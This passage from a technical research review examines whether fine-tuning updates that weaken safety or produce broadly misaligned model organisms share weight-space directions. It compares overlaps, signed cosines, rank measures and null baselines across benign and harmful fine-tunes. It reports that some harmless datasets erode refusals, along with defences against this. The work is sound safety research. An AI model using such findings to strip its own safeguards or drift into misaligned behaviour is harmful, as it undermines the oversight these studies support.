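The test could easily miss a small shared component. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space overlap by 0.100 on average. If they share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the average rises only to 0.108. Suppose the harmful and alignment updates share a safety direction in this way, while general learning gives the useful and harmful updates an overlap of 0.3. The overlaps would then rank in the order Ponkshe and colleagues found, despite the shared safety direction.

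A closer control gives some evidence of such a component. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on two harmless datasets with the same answers, and only one weakened the model's refusals. The signed cosine between the two updates was 0.62, so most of what they had in common was unrelated to the loss of safety. The update that weakened refusals was barely closer than the control update to two openly harmful fine-tunes, with cosines of 0.30 against 0.29 for one and 0.14 against 0.11 for the other.

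Wang and colleagues also compared the updates on only the 5% of weights where the two harmless fine-tunes differed most. The cosines with the harmful fine-tunes on those weights were 0.23 versus 0.20, and 0.13 versus 0.04. The second gap suggests a small shared component, but selecting weights where the two harmless updates differ tends to enlarge any gap between their cosines. All the runs also used the same LoRA initialization, which may have raised every cosine.

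Behavioural results also suggest a mixture of general and specific effects. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that avoiding training examples whose gradients conflict strongly with safety cut the attack success rate on a fine-tuned model from 83.00% to 54.20%. Over half of the attacks still succeeded, so conflict with safety explains part of the damage, and ordinary fine-tuning can cause much of the rest.

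A safety-related signal may also lie outside the singular directions that MSO emphasises. Those are the directions in which the weights moved furthest, but a small movement can have a large effect on behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) instead defines an alignment subspace by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's outputs are to each change in its weights. With full fine-tuning, overlap with this subspace separated dangerous from safer training sets among seven datasets, including the bad medical and risky financial advice used for model organisms.

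### Later searches and defences

The results of attempts to locate safety in particular weights depend on the standard of comparison. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used each of ten safety datasets to select the weights most important for safety. They measured agreement as the number of weights in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one. For one method that selected the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, this ratio was 0.29. It fell to 0.18 after they removed weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

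Li, Su and colleagues call such overlap low to moderate because a true safety region should give a ratio near 1. But ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common, so even 0.18 is far above chance. The overlap might reflect safety, or some weights might score highly on almost any dataset. Comparing this ratio with the ratio for ten unrelated harmless datasets would help distinguish these explanations.

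*Safety at One Shot* (2026) makes the more positive claim that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, which the gradient from a single refusal example nearly spans. But low rank doesn't show that the subspace is specific to safety, since the gradients might be similar only because refusals are worded alike. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) starts from the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues that safety and general learning are entangled in the original weights, and tries to separate them by representing those weights differently.

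Newer defences challenge the strict trade-off. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) penalise, during fine-tuning, any part of an update that departs from the alignment direction. Averaged over training sets with 0 to 20% harmful data, this cut unsafe answers from 21.52% to 4.08%, while task accuracy rose from 83.26% to 83.78%. A penalty during training lets the model learn the task another way, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues remove directions from a finished update.

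The success of AsFT doesn't show that the alignment direction is special. Yang and colleagues argue that it is because harmful updates had an average cosine of 0.0006 with it, compared with 0.0085 for "random" updates. But two independent random vectors with ten million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, so 0.0006 isn't unusually close to orthogonal, and 0.0085 is far larger than chance would produce. Since harmful updates lie almost entirely outside the alignment direction, the penalty may work largely by keeping updates small. A penalty built around a random direction would test this.

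*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes GuardSpace, a defence that preserves safety by limiting which inputs an update responds to. It includes a projector that prevents fine-tuning from shifting the model's activations on harmful prompts. Removing the projector raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.60% to 52.00%, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task barely changed, from 28.00% to 28.60%. MSO could miss this selectivity because it compares only output directions, so a search for shared misalignment directions should also examine which inputs each update responds to.

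## Fine-tunes on instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Ponkshe and colleagues compared harmful and useful updates from datasets that also differed in subject, style and length, so the overlap between the updates is hard to interpret. Altaf used no harmful data and measured how much ordinary fine-tunes of one model overlap when they share a training recipe. None of these models is misaligned, so the study does not test any claim about misalignment directions. It does provide baseline figures, which the overlap between misaligned models would have to exceed to support such a claim.

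### The training runs

Altaf trained all the attention and MLP weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instruction-answer pairs, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the word order scrambled within each article. The scrambled text keeps the original word frequencies but leaves almost nothing else to learn.

All runs used the same optimizer settings and made three passes through about 1.75 million tokens on Qwen or 1.9 million on SmolLM2. Despite the equal token counts, the code runs took about 700 steps and the instruction runs about 1,850, because Python files are long and fill each training example. Altaf therefore added a code run on each model with as many steps as the instruction run, which required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens. Altaf also repeated the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs with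 a new random seed and a new sample of data. The one remaining mismatch was that the models learned only from the answers in the instruction runs, but from every token in the others.

In a first round of runs, Altaf stored the weights in a 16-bit format, which rounded small updates away, so 77–98% of the weights never changed. The published runs use 32-bit weights, and at most about one in 100,000 of them stayed the same.

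Altaf also ran DPO on the Qwen instruction model using 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run with a new seed and did a control run with half the labels swapped. Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Seven pairs consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, three cover successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three compare a maths or coding specialist with its base model.

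### Why measures of rank disagree

Researchers often summarise an update by its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. Fully fine-tuned updates almost always have full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use softer measures. The next table gives five such measures for the Qwen instruction update and for noise, here the difference between two random initialisations of the model. All values are fractions of full rank, averaged over the 168 matrices.

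| Measure | Definition | Update | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | Directions needed to hold 90% of the energy | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴ | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% |
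| Stable rank | Σσ²/σ₁² | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

By the threshold count, the update looks almost like noise. By stable rank, it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise.

A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose a matrix has 100 directions, one with singular value 10 and 99 with singular value 1. All 100 pass the threshold, so the threshold count is 100% of full rank. The entropy effective rank is 88% and the 90% energy rank is 81%. But the strong direction has half the energy, so the participation ratio is 4% and the stable rank is 2%.

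Real updates have a milder version of this shape. The strongest direction of the Qwen instruction update holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, and most of the rest is spread over a long tail of weak directions. The update is still far more concentrated than noise after the strongest direction is removed from both, with a stable rank of 0.126 compared with 0.440.

Three of the measures are closely related. If pᵢ is the share of the energy in direction i, they correspond to different values of α in

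R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 the formula counts the directions with any energy, which the threshold count approximates. At α = 2 it gives the participation ratio, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the stable rank. A larger α gives the strongest directions more influence, so the gap from noise grows with α for any spectrum with a larger share of its energy in the top directions than noise has. Altaf treats this growth as a warning about the choice of measure rather than a finding about fine-tuning. The threshold is just as arbitrary as α, and raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value widens the gap from 2% to 18%.

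Earlier studies had mostly counted the directions in an update. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 7B further on code and found that capturing 90% of an update's energy took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA update has. They produced a similar spectrum by adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix, and concluded that the spectra of fully fine-tuned weights were unremarkable. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported that the rank of updates from reinforcement learning and preference training was 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. Altaf's counts are consistent with both results, but such counts are about as high for noise and barely reflect how concentrated an update's energy is in its top directions.

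Measuring the whole weight matrix W instead of the update ΔW reveals even less about what the update did. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, hardly changes the effective rank of W, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf compared the real update of Qwen3-0.6B with random updates of the same size. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and a random one by 0.5%. Yet the random updates cut the base model's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the real update produced an assistant that scored 64.5%. A nearly constant effective rank therefore doesn't show whether an update improved or ruined the model.

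### Concentration and training data

The instruction updates do not stand out in concentration from the Wikipedia and code updates, which suggests that concentration is not a mark of instruction training. On Qwen, the stable ranks are 0.097 for instructions, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code, and a second seed moves each by at most 0.0014. The data matters more on SmolLM2, where the stable ranks are 0.025 for instructions, 0.020 for Wikipedia and 0.034 for code, and a second seed moves each by at most 0.0003. But the instruction update still falls between the other two. The code runs were shorter, but that does not explain their higher stable rank on SmolLM2, because training on code for as many steps as on instructions raised it further, to 0.042.

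Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update on both models, with a stable rank of 0.042 on Qwen and 0.009 on SmolLM2. A single direction held 9% of the energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. The models predicted this text badly, with an average training loss on Qwen of 5.40, against 2.23 for intact Wikipedia articles. Altaf tested whether the update mainly makes frequent words more likely. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the effect of the strongest direction on word probabilities correlated with word frequency at 0.33. But the correlation was 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code, so the effect is not specific to scrambled text. The cause of the concentration remains unknown, and there was only one scrambled-text run per model.

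Training on scrambled text concentrates a model's update even more than training on useful text does, though it teaches the model little and does not teach it bad behaviour. An unusually concentrated update in an organism is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned one compact feature for bad behaviour.

The released models don't show a mark of instruction training either. All thirteen updates are close to noise by the threshold count, but 1.6 to 27 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Among the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the coding specialist's update is more concentrated than the instruction-tuned version's (stable ranks of 0.194 and 0.280). Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the order reverses (0.191 for the coding specialist and 0.051 for the instruction-tuned version). These models differ in both the content and the amount of training, so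 this comparison is less controlled than the one between Altaf's own runs.

When the training recipe is fixed, spectra can still carry information about what a model learned. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained LoRA updates with DPO on several objectives, including one that inverted the preference for harmless answers. A classifier using summaries of the spectra separated every pair of objectives perfectly. Across 24 of the updates, geometry and compliance with harmful requests had a rank correlation of 0.72. A classifier can combine many small differences between matrices that disappear in an average like Altaf's, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Paul concludes that a monitor would need separate calibration for each training method, so a spectral signature learned from one recipe might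 not work on another.

### Directions common to unrelated fine-tunes

Two updates can have equally concentrated spectra but use different directions, so Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair and computed their signed cosine. The next table gives both measures, averaged over matrices. The last column shows how many of the first run's training rows the second run also used, measured on Qwen.

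| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Signed cosine, Qwen | Signed cosine, SmolLM2 | Shared rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 | 1% |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 | – |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 | – |
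| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 | – |
| Instructions and scrambled text | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | – |
| Wikipedia and scrambled text | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 100% |
| Instructions and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

Fine-tunes on Wikipedia and Python code overlap five or six times as much as chance predicts. Suppose a study of Qwen2.5-0.5B found an overlap of 0.20 between a bad-medicine fine-tune and an insecure-code fine-tune. That would be five times the chance level, but fine-tunes on Wikipedia and Python code would have produced the same figure.

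The benign baseline also differs greatly between the two models. After subtracting chance, the average overlap between instructions, Wikipedia and code is about 66% of the seed-to-seed overlap on Qwen, but only 24% on SmolLM2 (percentages calculated here from the table). This suggests that a study needs to run benign controls on the same model as its harmful fine-tunes, since figures from another model could be far off.

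The signed cosines separate related from unrelated runs much more sharply than the overlaps do. On Qwen, the lowest overlap between two seeds is only 1.2 times the highest overlap between unrelated datasets, while the same ratio for the signed cosine is 13. Updates from unrelated data must therefore write to some of the same output directions but respond to different inputs or push with different signs. Altaf concludes that their overlap comes from directions that fine-tuning uses in general, not from agreement between the updates.

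Even these small cosines are larger than expected under the isotropic null, where the average over Qwen's 168 matrices would have a standard deviation of about 0.0001. The cosine of 0.002 between the instruction and scrambled-text fine-tunes is about 15 standard deviations from zero.

The comparison between Wikipedia and scrambled text shows that two models can have a larger signed cosine without having learned the same skill. The two runs used the same documents, but scrambling removed the grammar from one set. Their cosines of 0.068 and 0.100 are more than ten times those of unrelated pairs, and shared vocabulary may be enough to explain them. The three advice datasets used to make misaligned organisms also share much of their wording and format, so models trained on harmless versions of them could have higher cosines than models trained on Wikipedia and code.

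Mukherjee and colleagues found a related overlap in the weights that fine-tuning changes. In their DPO experiments, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in a run with a different seed, compared with 36.7% for weights picked at random. When the runs differed in dataset instead, the larger set of changed weights contained 67.1% of the smaller, again compared with 36.7% by chance, so new data did not reduce the overlap in this comparison. Which weights change seems to depend heavily on something other than the data, although rounding in the 16-bit checkpoints also affects which weights count as changed.

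### Real and swapped preferences

The swapped-label experiment holds the text fixed and changes only what the model should learn from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair of answers:

−βw [∇log π(preferred answer) − ∇log π(rejected answer)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the training. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when training so far has favoured the wrong answer. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of the bracket. At the start of training, w is ½ for every pair, so a swap exactly reverses the pair's contribution. If a random half of the pairs have swapped labels, the preferences cancel on average.

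The control worked as intended. On about 190 held-out pairs, it favoured the preferred answer 51% of the time, while the two real DPO models did so 65% and 74% of the time. Its update was still the same size as the real ones and had almost the same stable rank (0.055, compared with 0.053 for the first real run).

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, describe a similar shape in LoRA updates from preference training, with a compact head and a weaker tail. When they loaded the parts separately, the head produced most of the visible change in behaviour. The head may contain what a model learned from preferences, but Altaf's control shows that an update can have this shape even when there are no preferences to learn.

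Overlap barely distinguishes the control from the second real run, but the signed cosine does. The cosine is 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. Shared training rows may contribute to the difference between 0.084 and 0.001, so it can't safely be attributed to the preferences that the real runs learned.

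Both measured cosines could appear even if the models had memorised individual training pairs and learned nothing general. In a simplified model, each pair adds its own piece to the update, and all the pieces have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. Two runs would then agree only on the pairs they share. The real runs share 16% of their pairs, so their cosine would be 0.16, which is more than the measured 0.084. The second real run also shares 16% of its pairs with the control, but half of those have opposite labels, so their contributions would cancel and give a cosine of zero, close to the measured 0.001.

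The same model predicts a cosine of zero between the first real run and the control, since they prefer the same answer in half their pairs and opposite answers in the other half. The measured value is 0.040, so part of the update probably depends on the prompts and answers themselves, whichever answer was preferred. A positive cosine also does not require shared rows, since the two Wikipedia runs on Qwen share only 1% of their rows and still have a cosine of 0.080.

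Altaf therefore does not treat the cosines as a measure of preference learning. Real runs on separate sets of pairs would remove the ambiguity. A run on another separate set with every label swapped would be a stronger test, because if there is a general preference direction, that run should have a negative cosine with the real runs.

### From ordinary to misaligned fine-tunes

The sizes of Altaf's overlaps may not carry over to the published organisms. The two models have at most half a billion parameters, whereas organisms often have several billion, and many organisms use LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Altaf repeated the main runs only once and the scrambled-text and step-matched runs not at all. The published intervals measure variation between layers within a run, not variation between training runs.

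The second runs changed both the seed and the data sample. Their overlap with the first runs is a useful upper reference for a study whose harmful datasets come from different samples of text. It is less suitable for a study that repeats a run on identical data, because the overlap between seeds would probably be higher.

Altaf's choice of controls should carry over more easily than the numbers. For a claim about misalignment, a matched benign control serves the same purpose as Altaf's Wikipedia and code runs.

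### Checking a model's ancestry

An update is only meaningful if the researcher subtracts the right starting weights, and with OLMo 2 1B it is easy to subtract the wrong ones. The model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025) lists the released base model as its starting point. The card for that base model, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, describes the main version as the final checkpoint and suggests fine-tuning from it. But Altaf found the two models' weights to be unrelated, with a cosine of 0.00. The file listing for Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B* shows that Altaf tested the latest revision on the main branch, so anyone who downloaded the model in the usual way would have had the same problem.

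The mismatch was visible in the cosine but not in the spectrum, and Altaf used the cosine to find the likely parent among the checkpoints that Ai2 had published separately. Ai2 states that it used only the third of three runs in the last phase of pretraining, and the final checkpoint of that run had a cosine of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model. The other two runs reached 0.991, so a high cosine shows that two models are related but doesn't by itself identify the parent.

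Subtracting the wrong parent can also create an apparent shared direction. If D is the true parent minus the wrong one, two fine-tunes with true updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ will appear to have updates ΔW₁ + D and ΔW₂ + D. The real OLMo update is 9.8% as long as the weights. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal length differ by about 141% of that length, so with an unrelated parent, D would be about 14 times as long as a real update. If ΔW₁, ΔW₂ and D were perpendicular to one another, the apparent updates would have a signed cosine of 0.995, even though the true updates had a cosine of zero.

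A plain cosine is enough to catch this mistake, but it can miss a real relationship if someone has reordered a model's hidden units, the intermediate values inside an MLP layer. Reordering them consistently leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this symmetry to test whether two models are independent. The test matches each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 tends to match unit 2, and so on, whereas the matches between independent models should be in random order. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs. A second version aligns the units before comparing them, so it also works when someone has reordered them, but it no longer gives exact p-values.

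## Overlap that comes from the pretrained model

Altaf found that unrelated fine-tunes share output directions, and many of these probably come from the pretrained model. All the fine-tunes start from its weights, and those weights help determine which directions are strong in the training gradients.

### How gradients inherit directions

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. For each token, training computes an error vector δ, which measures how the loss would change if each output of the layer changed slightly. The gradient for W is a sum over tokens:

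∇L = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + …

Each term is an outer product, a matrix of rank one. A text of n tokens therefore gives a gradient of rank at most n, as *Backward Lens* (2024) points out. A step along this gradient changes the layer's output only along combinations of the δ's, and only for inputs with a component along the x's.

In practice, a few activation directions account for most of a layer's gradient. In *AGZO*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews and compared each layer's gradient with the activations entering that layer. The ten strongest activation directions, out of about 750, were usually enough to reproduce almost the whole gradient. If the same directions are strong in the model's activations on most text, gradients from medical advice and from Python code will share them. The error signals for both tasks also pass backwards through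 the same pretrained weights, which amplify some directions more than others.

The outer products also explain why two updates can share directions and still have a signed cosine near zero. For single tokens, the inner product of two gradients factorises:

⟨δxᵀ, δ′x′ᵀ⟩ = (δ·δ′)(x·x′)

The cosine between the gradients is therefore the cosine between the errors times the cosine between the inputs. If two inputs have a cosine of 0.6 and their errors have a cosine of −0.1, the gradients have a cosine of −0.06. Over many tokens from unrelated texts, errors may lie along the same few lines but point in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction, so the products largely cancel. This fits the high overlap and tiny signed cosines in Altaf's results.

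### The covariance-matched null

A covariance-matched null replaces the equal variances of the isotropic null with the variance that each direction has in real data. Let u and v be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along its principal directions. Averaging over v turns vvᵀ into Σ, and averaging over u then gives

E[(u·v)²] = E[uᵀvvᵀu] = E[uᵀΣu] = tr(Σ²) = λ₁² + λ₂² + …

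The average squared length of each vector is tr(Σ) = λ₁ + λ₂ + …, so

expected squared cosine ≈ tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² = 1/participation ratio

The result is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. The error is small when the vectors' lengths vary little. For Gaussian vectors with a participation ratio of 50, the squared length has a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean.

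In 4,096 dimensions, a participation ratio of 50 gives an expected squared cosine of 0.02. This is about 82 times the value expected under the isotropic null, which is 1/4,096, or 0.00024.

Real activations can be even more uneven. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models with a residual stream 768 numbers wide. The stream's participation ratio fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. The formula gives expected squared cosines of about 0.1 in the middle layers and 0.014 or less at the last, compared with 0.0013 for isotropic activations. A study that compares activation directions at several layers therefore needs a separate baseline for each layer.

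Uneven variance also raises the overlap between subspaces. If all the variance lay evenly in 50 of the 4,096 directions, two random 16-dimensional subspaces drawn from them would overlap by 16/50, or 0.32, instead of 0.004. The strongest directions of two real updates could overlap even more, because an update adds up gradients from many tokens, and the top directions of a large sample approach those of Σ. Two updates with nothing specific in common could then have an overlap close to 1.

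### Signed cosines and shared means

Uneven variance widens the spread of the signed cosine but leaves its average at zero. If u and v are independent, the average of u·v is the dot product of their means, which is zero here. In the example, the standard deviation is 1/√50, or about 0.14, compared with 0.016 under the isotropic null. A cosine of 0.1 between two activation directions is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, but less than one under the covariance-matched null.

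The spread is much smaller for weight updates, because the cosine between two updates depends on both their input and output directions. If these directions vary independently and each has a participation ratio of 50, the expected squared cosine is 1/(50 × 50), and the standard deviation of the signed cosine is 0.02. The same unevenness that raises the overlap of output directions to 0.32 therefore leaves most signed cosines between weight updates within 0.04 of zero.

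Averaging over 168 independent matrices would reduce this standard deviation to about 0.0015. Altaf's signed cosine of 0.002 between the instruction and scrambled-text fine-tunes would then be unremarkable, even though it is far outside the isotropic range. However, the participation ratio of 50 is an illustration that Altaf did not measure.

Consistently positive signed cosines require the updates to share a nonzero mean. If each update is a common vector plus independent noise, the expected cosine is the fraction of the update's squared length that comes from the common vector. Altaf's signed cosines between unrelated datasets were all positive on both models. This would rarely happen if the mean were zero, so ordinary fine-tunes probably share a small common component as well as the same uneven variance.

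### The first step of fine-tuning on insecure code

Nadaf tested whether the gradient from insecure code points towards broad misalignment before any training has taken place. The experiment used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 195 prompts unrelated to the training data, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The misalignment margin of a prompt is

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

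The gradient of M with respect to the weights is the direction that raises the margin fastest. Nadaf compared it with the first step the Adam optimizer would take on each dataset. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step both averages come from a single batch, so each gradient entry g becomes g/|g|, which is its sign, and the step is the negative of these signs times the learning rate.

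| Direction in weight space | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on shuffled insecure code | 0.0317 |
| First step on benign chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on educational code | 0.0179 |
| Finished organisms (finance, sports, medicine) | 0.0037, 0.0033, 0.0028 |
| Random signs | 0.000003 |

The shuffled data keeps the insecure code's tokens, but the answers no longer correspond to the requests. The values in the table are averages over the 195 prompts. For statistical tests, Nadaf grouped related prompts into 75 clusters and weighted the clusters equally, which gives averages of 0.0316 for shuffled code, 0.0233 for benign chat and 0.0192 for insecure code.

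A large cosine is not evidence that the data is harmful. Benign chat and shuffled code both have larger cosines than insecure code, and both differences are statistically significant. Insecure code looks strongly linked to misalignment when compared with the random direction, because its cosine is more than 6,000 times as large.

Uneven variance alone probably doesn't explain this common level, because it would produce negative cosines as often as positive ones. All the directions built from real text had positive averages, and for insecure code only 7 of the 75 clusters were negative. Text gradients and the margin's gradient therefore seem to share a mean, but Nadaf does not establish what it consists of. The mean may arise because almost any new text makes the model's usual aligned answers less likely, but in the one case where Nadaf tracked those answers separately, they became more likely.

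The finished organisms score five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code, even though they are the models that are actually misaligned. They learned from advice rather than code, so the comparison varies both the subject and the training stage. A small cosine also does not mean that their updates failed to raise the margin, because the gradient at the starting weights describes only the region near those weights, and a full training run moves outside it.

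The more informative comparison is between insecure code and the educational control, whose answers contain the same code. Nadaf measured both steps against the same margin gradient on each prompt, so the difference is

⟨∇M, u_insecure⟩ − ⟨∇M, u_educational⟩ = ⟨∇M, u_insecure − u_educational⟩

Taking the difference cancels whatever the two steps share, including the unexplained common part. The difference was 0.0014 in cosine, about 7% of the common level. It was positive in 69% of the clusters, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0001, the smallest value the test could return. So when the code is identical, a request with no legitimate purpose tilts the first step slightly towards misaligned answers.

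The tilt did not appear in the models' behaviour. After 375 steps of training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0%. The first-step values predicted which prompts' margins would move most during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the values for one dataset predicted the movement during training on the other nearly as well, so they mostly reflect which prompts' margins move easily.

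### Why a local change spreads

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues give conditions under which fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere, and cite emergent misalignment as a motivating case. They consider the lazy regime, in which the weights move so little that the outputs change almost linearly with them. There, the weight update lies almost entirely in the tangent space, the span of the output gradients at the training examples.

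Tangent-space overlap measures how strongly the model's outputs on some other set of inputs respond to movement in this space. For each direction in the tangent space, take the average squared change in those outputs per unit of squared movement. The smallest of these values is γ². If σ is the largest response of the training outputs to a unit movement and r is the vector of initial errors on the training examples, then

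spillover ≥ c(γ‖r‖/σ)²

where spillover is half the average squared change in the other outputs and c is a constant. The reasoning has two steps. To correct the training errors, the weights must move by a distance of at least about ‖r‖/σ. Every unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least γ on average, whichever direction in the tangent space it takes. Keeping the weights close to their starting point therefore cannot prevent spillover when γ is large.

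A linear model with output θ·x illustrates this. To raise the output at x = (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent adds (1, 0) to θ, which also raises the output at (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. The second output changes even though its input never appeared in training, because the gradients at the two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

The theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent, whereas language models usually learn from log-probabilities with Adam. Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on linear and simple non-linear models. The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the least responsive direction and every new example can add a less responsive one. It may therefore guarantee almost nothing for datasets with thousands of examples. The bound doesn't specify the direction of the change and would also apply to a harmless dataset with the same overlap, so it helps to explain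 why fine-tunes affect unrelated behaviour but not why the effect is harmful.

### Updates and the base model's singular vectors

If fine-tuning updates inherit directions from the pretrained model, they might align with the singular vectors of its weight matrices. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that fine-tuning leaves the leading singular vectors of these matrices nearly unchanged. They could swap the top 30 singular vectors between BERT models fine-tuned on different language tasks with little loss of accuracy, while replacing them with random vectors clearly hurt performance. A study that compares the singular vectors of two fine-tuned matrices, instead of their updates, will therefore find strong similarity regardless of the training data.

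The singular vectors usually change little because the update is small compared with W. In some matrices, however, Yu and colleagues found that the strongest part of the update was about as large as the strongest part of W and closely aligned with it. This alignment can make the updates from unrelated fine-tunes similar. If the leading directions of two updates each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same base singular vector and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.81, up to sign.

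Fine-tuning sometimes disturbs the dominant directions. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, compares real updates with Gaussian noise of the same size. It scores how well the dominant subspaces of W survive each change. The score averaged 0.667 in attention matrices and 0.721 in MLP matrices after noise, but 0.388 and 0.366 after real fine-tuning. The size of these updates alone therefore does not explain how much they disturb the dominant directions.

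The training method may matter as much as the data. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The paper identified the entries of each weight matrix that contribute most to its strongest singular directions. Reinforcement learning changed these entries less often than chance would predict and barely rotated the leading singular vectors. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written answers, rotated those vectors much more.

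They also compared five models trained by reinforcement learning from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, with various datasets and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they tabulated, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, versus 0.37 to 0.47 for changes placed at random. Two of the five models are successive versions of NV-ProRL, which may raise the averages somewhat.

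To test whether the base weights cause this agreement, Zhu and colleagues rotated or permuted attention weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's behaviour. They then trained the altered model and compared its weight changes with those from an ordinary run. Agreement fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others, so which entries change depends on the form of the base weights. But a rotation also changes which entries represent a given direction, so the two runs could have moved the model in the same functional direction while changing different entries. A test of shared directions would have to undo the rotation before comparing the updates.

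Other results suggest that the two training methods may differ less sharply. *GCPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning updates mostly avoid the dominant subspaces over a whole run, but individual steps sometimes overlap with them strongly, often before accuracy falls. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained two models on a card game and found that supervised and reinforcement learning rotated the singular vectors almost identically. Until someone resolves this disagreement, a study of model organisms made by supervised fine-tuning should not take its baseline from models trained by reinforcement learning.

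### Building a structured null

A covariance-matched null is the easiest to simulate. A researcher estimates Σ from activations or updates, multiplies standard normal vectors by Σ^(1/2), and orthonormalizes them to get a basis for a random subspace. The researcher repeats this many times and measures the overlap between the subspaces. The draws preserve the variance in each direction, but not the mean or any link to the content of the data.

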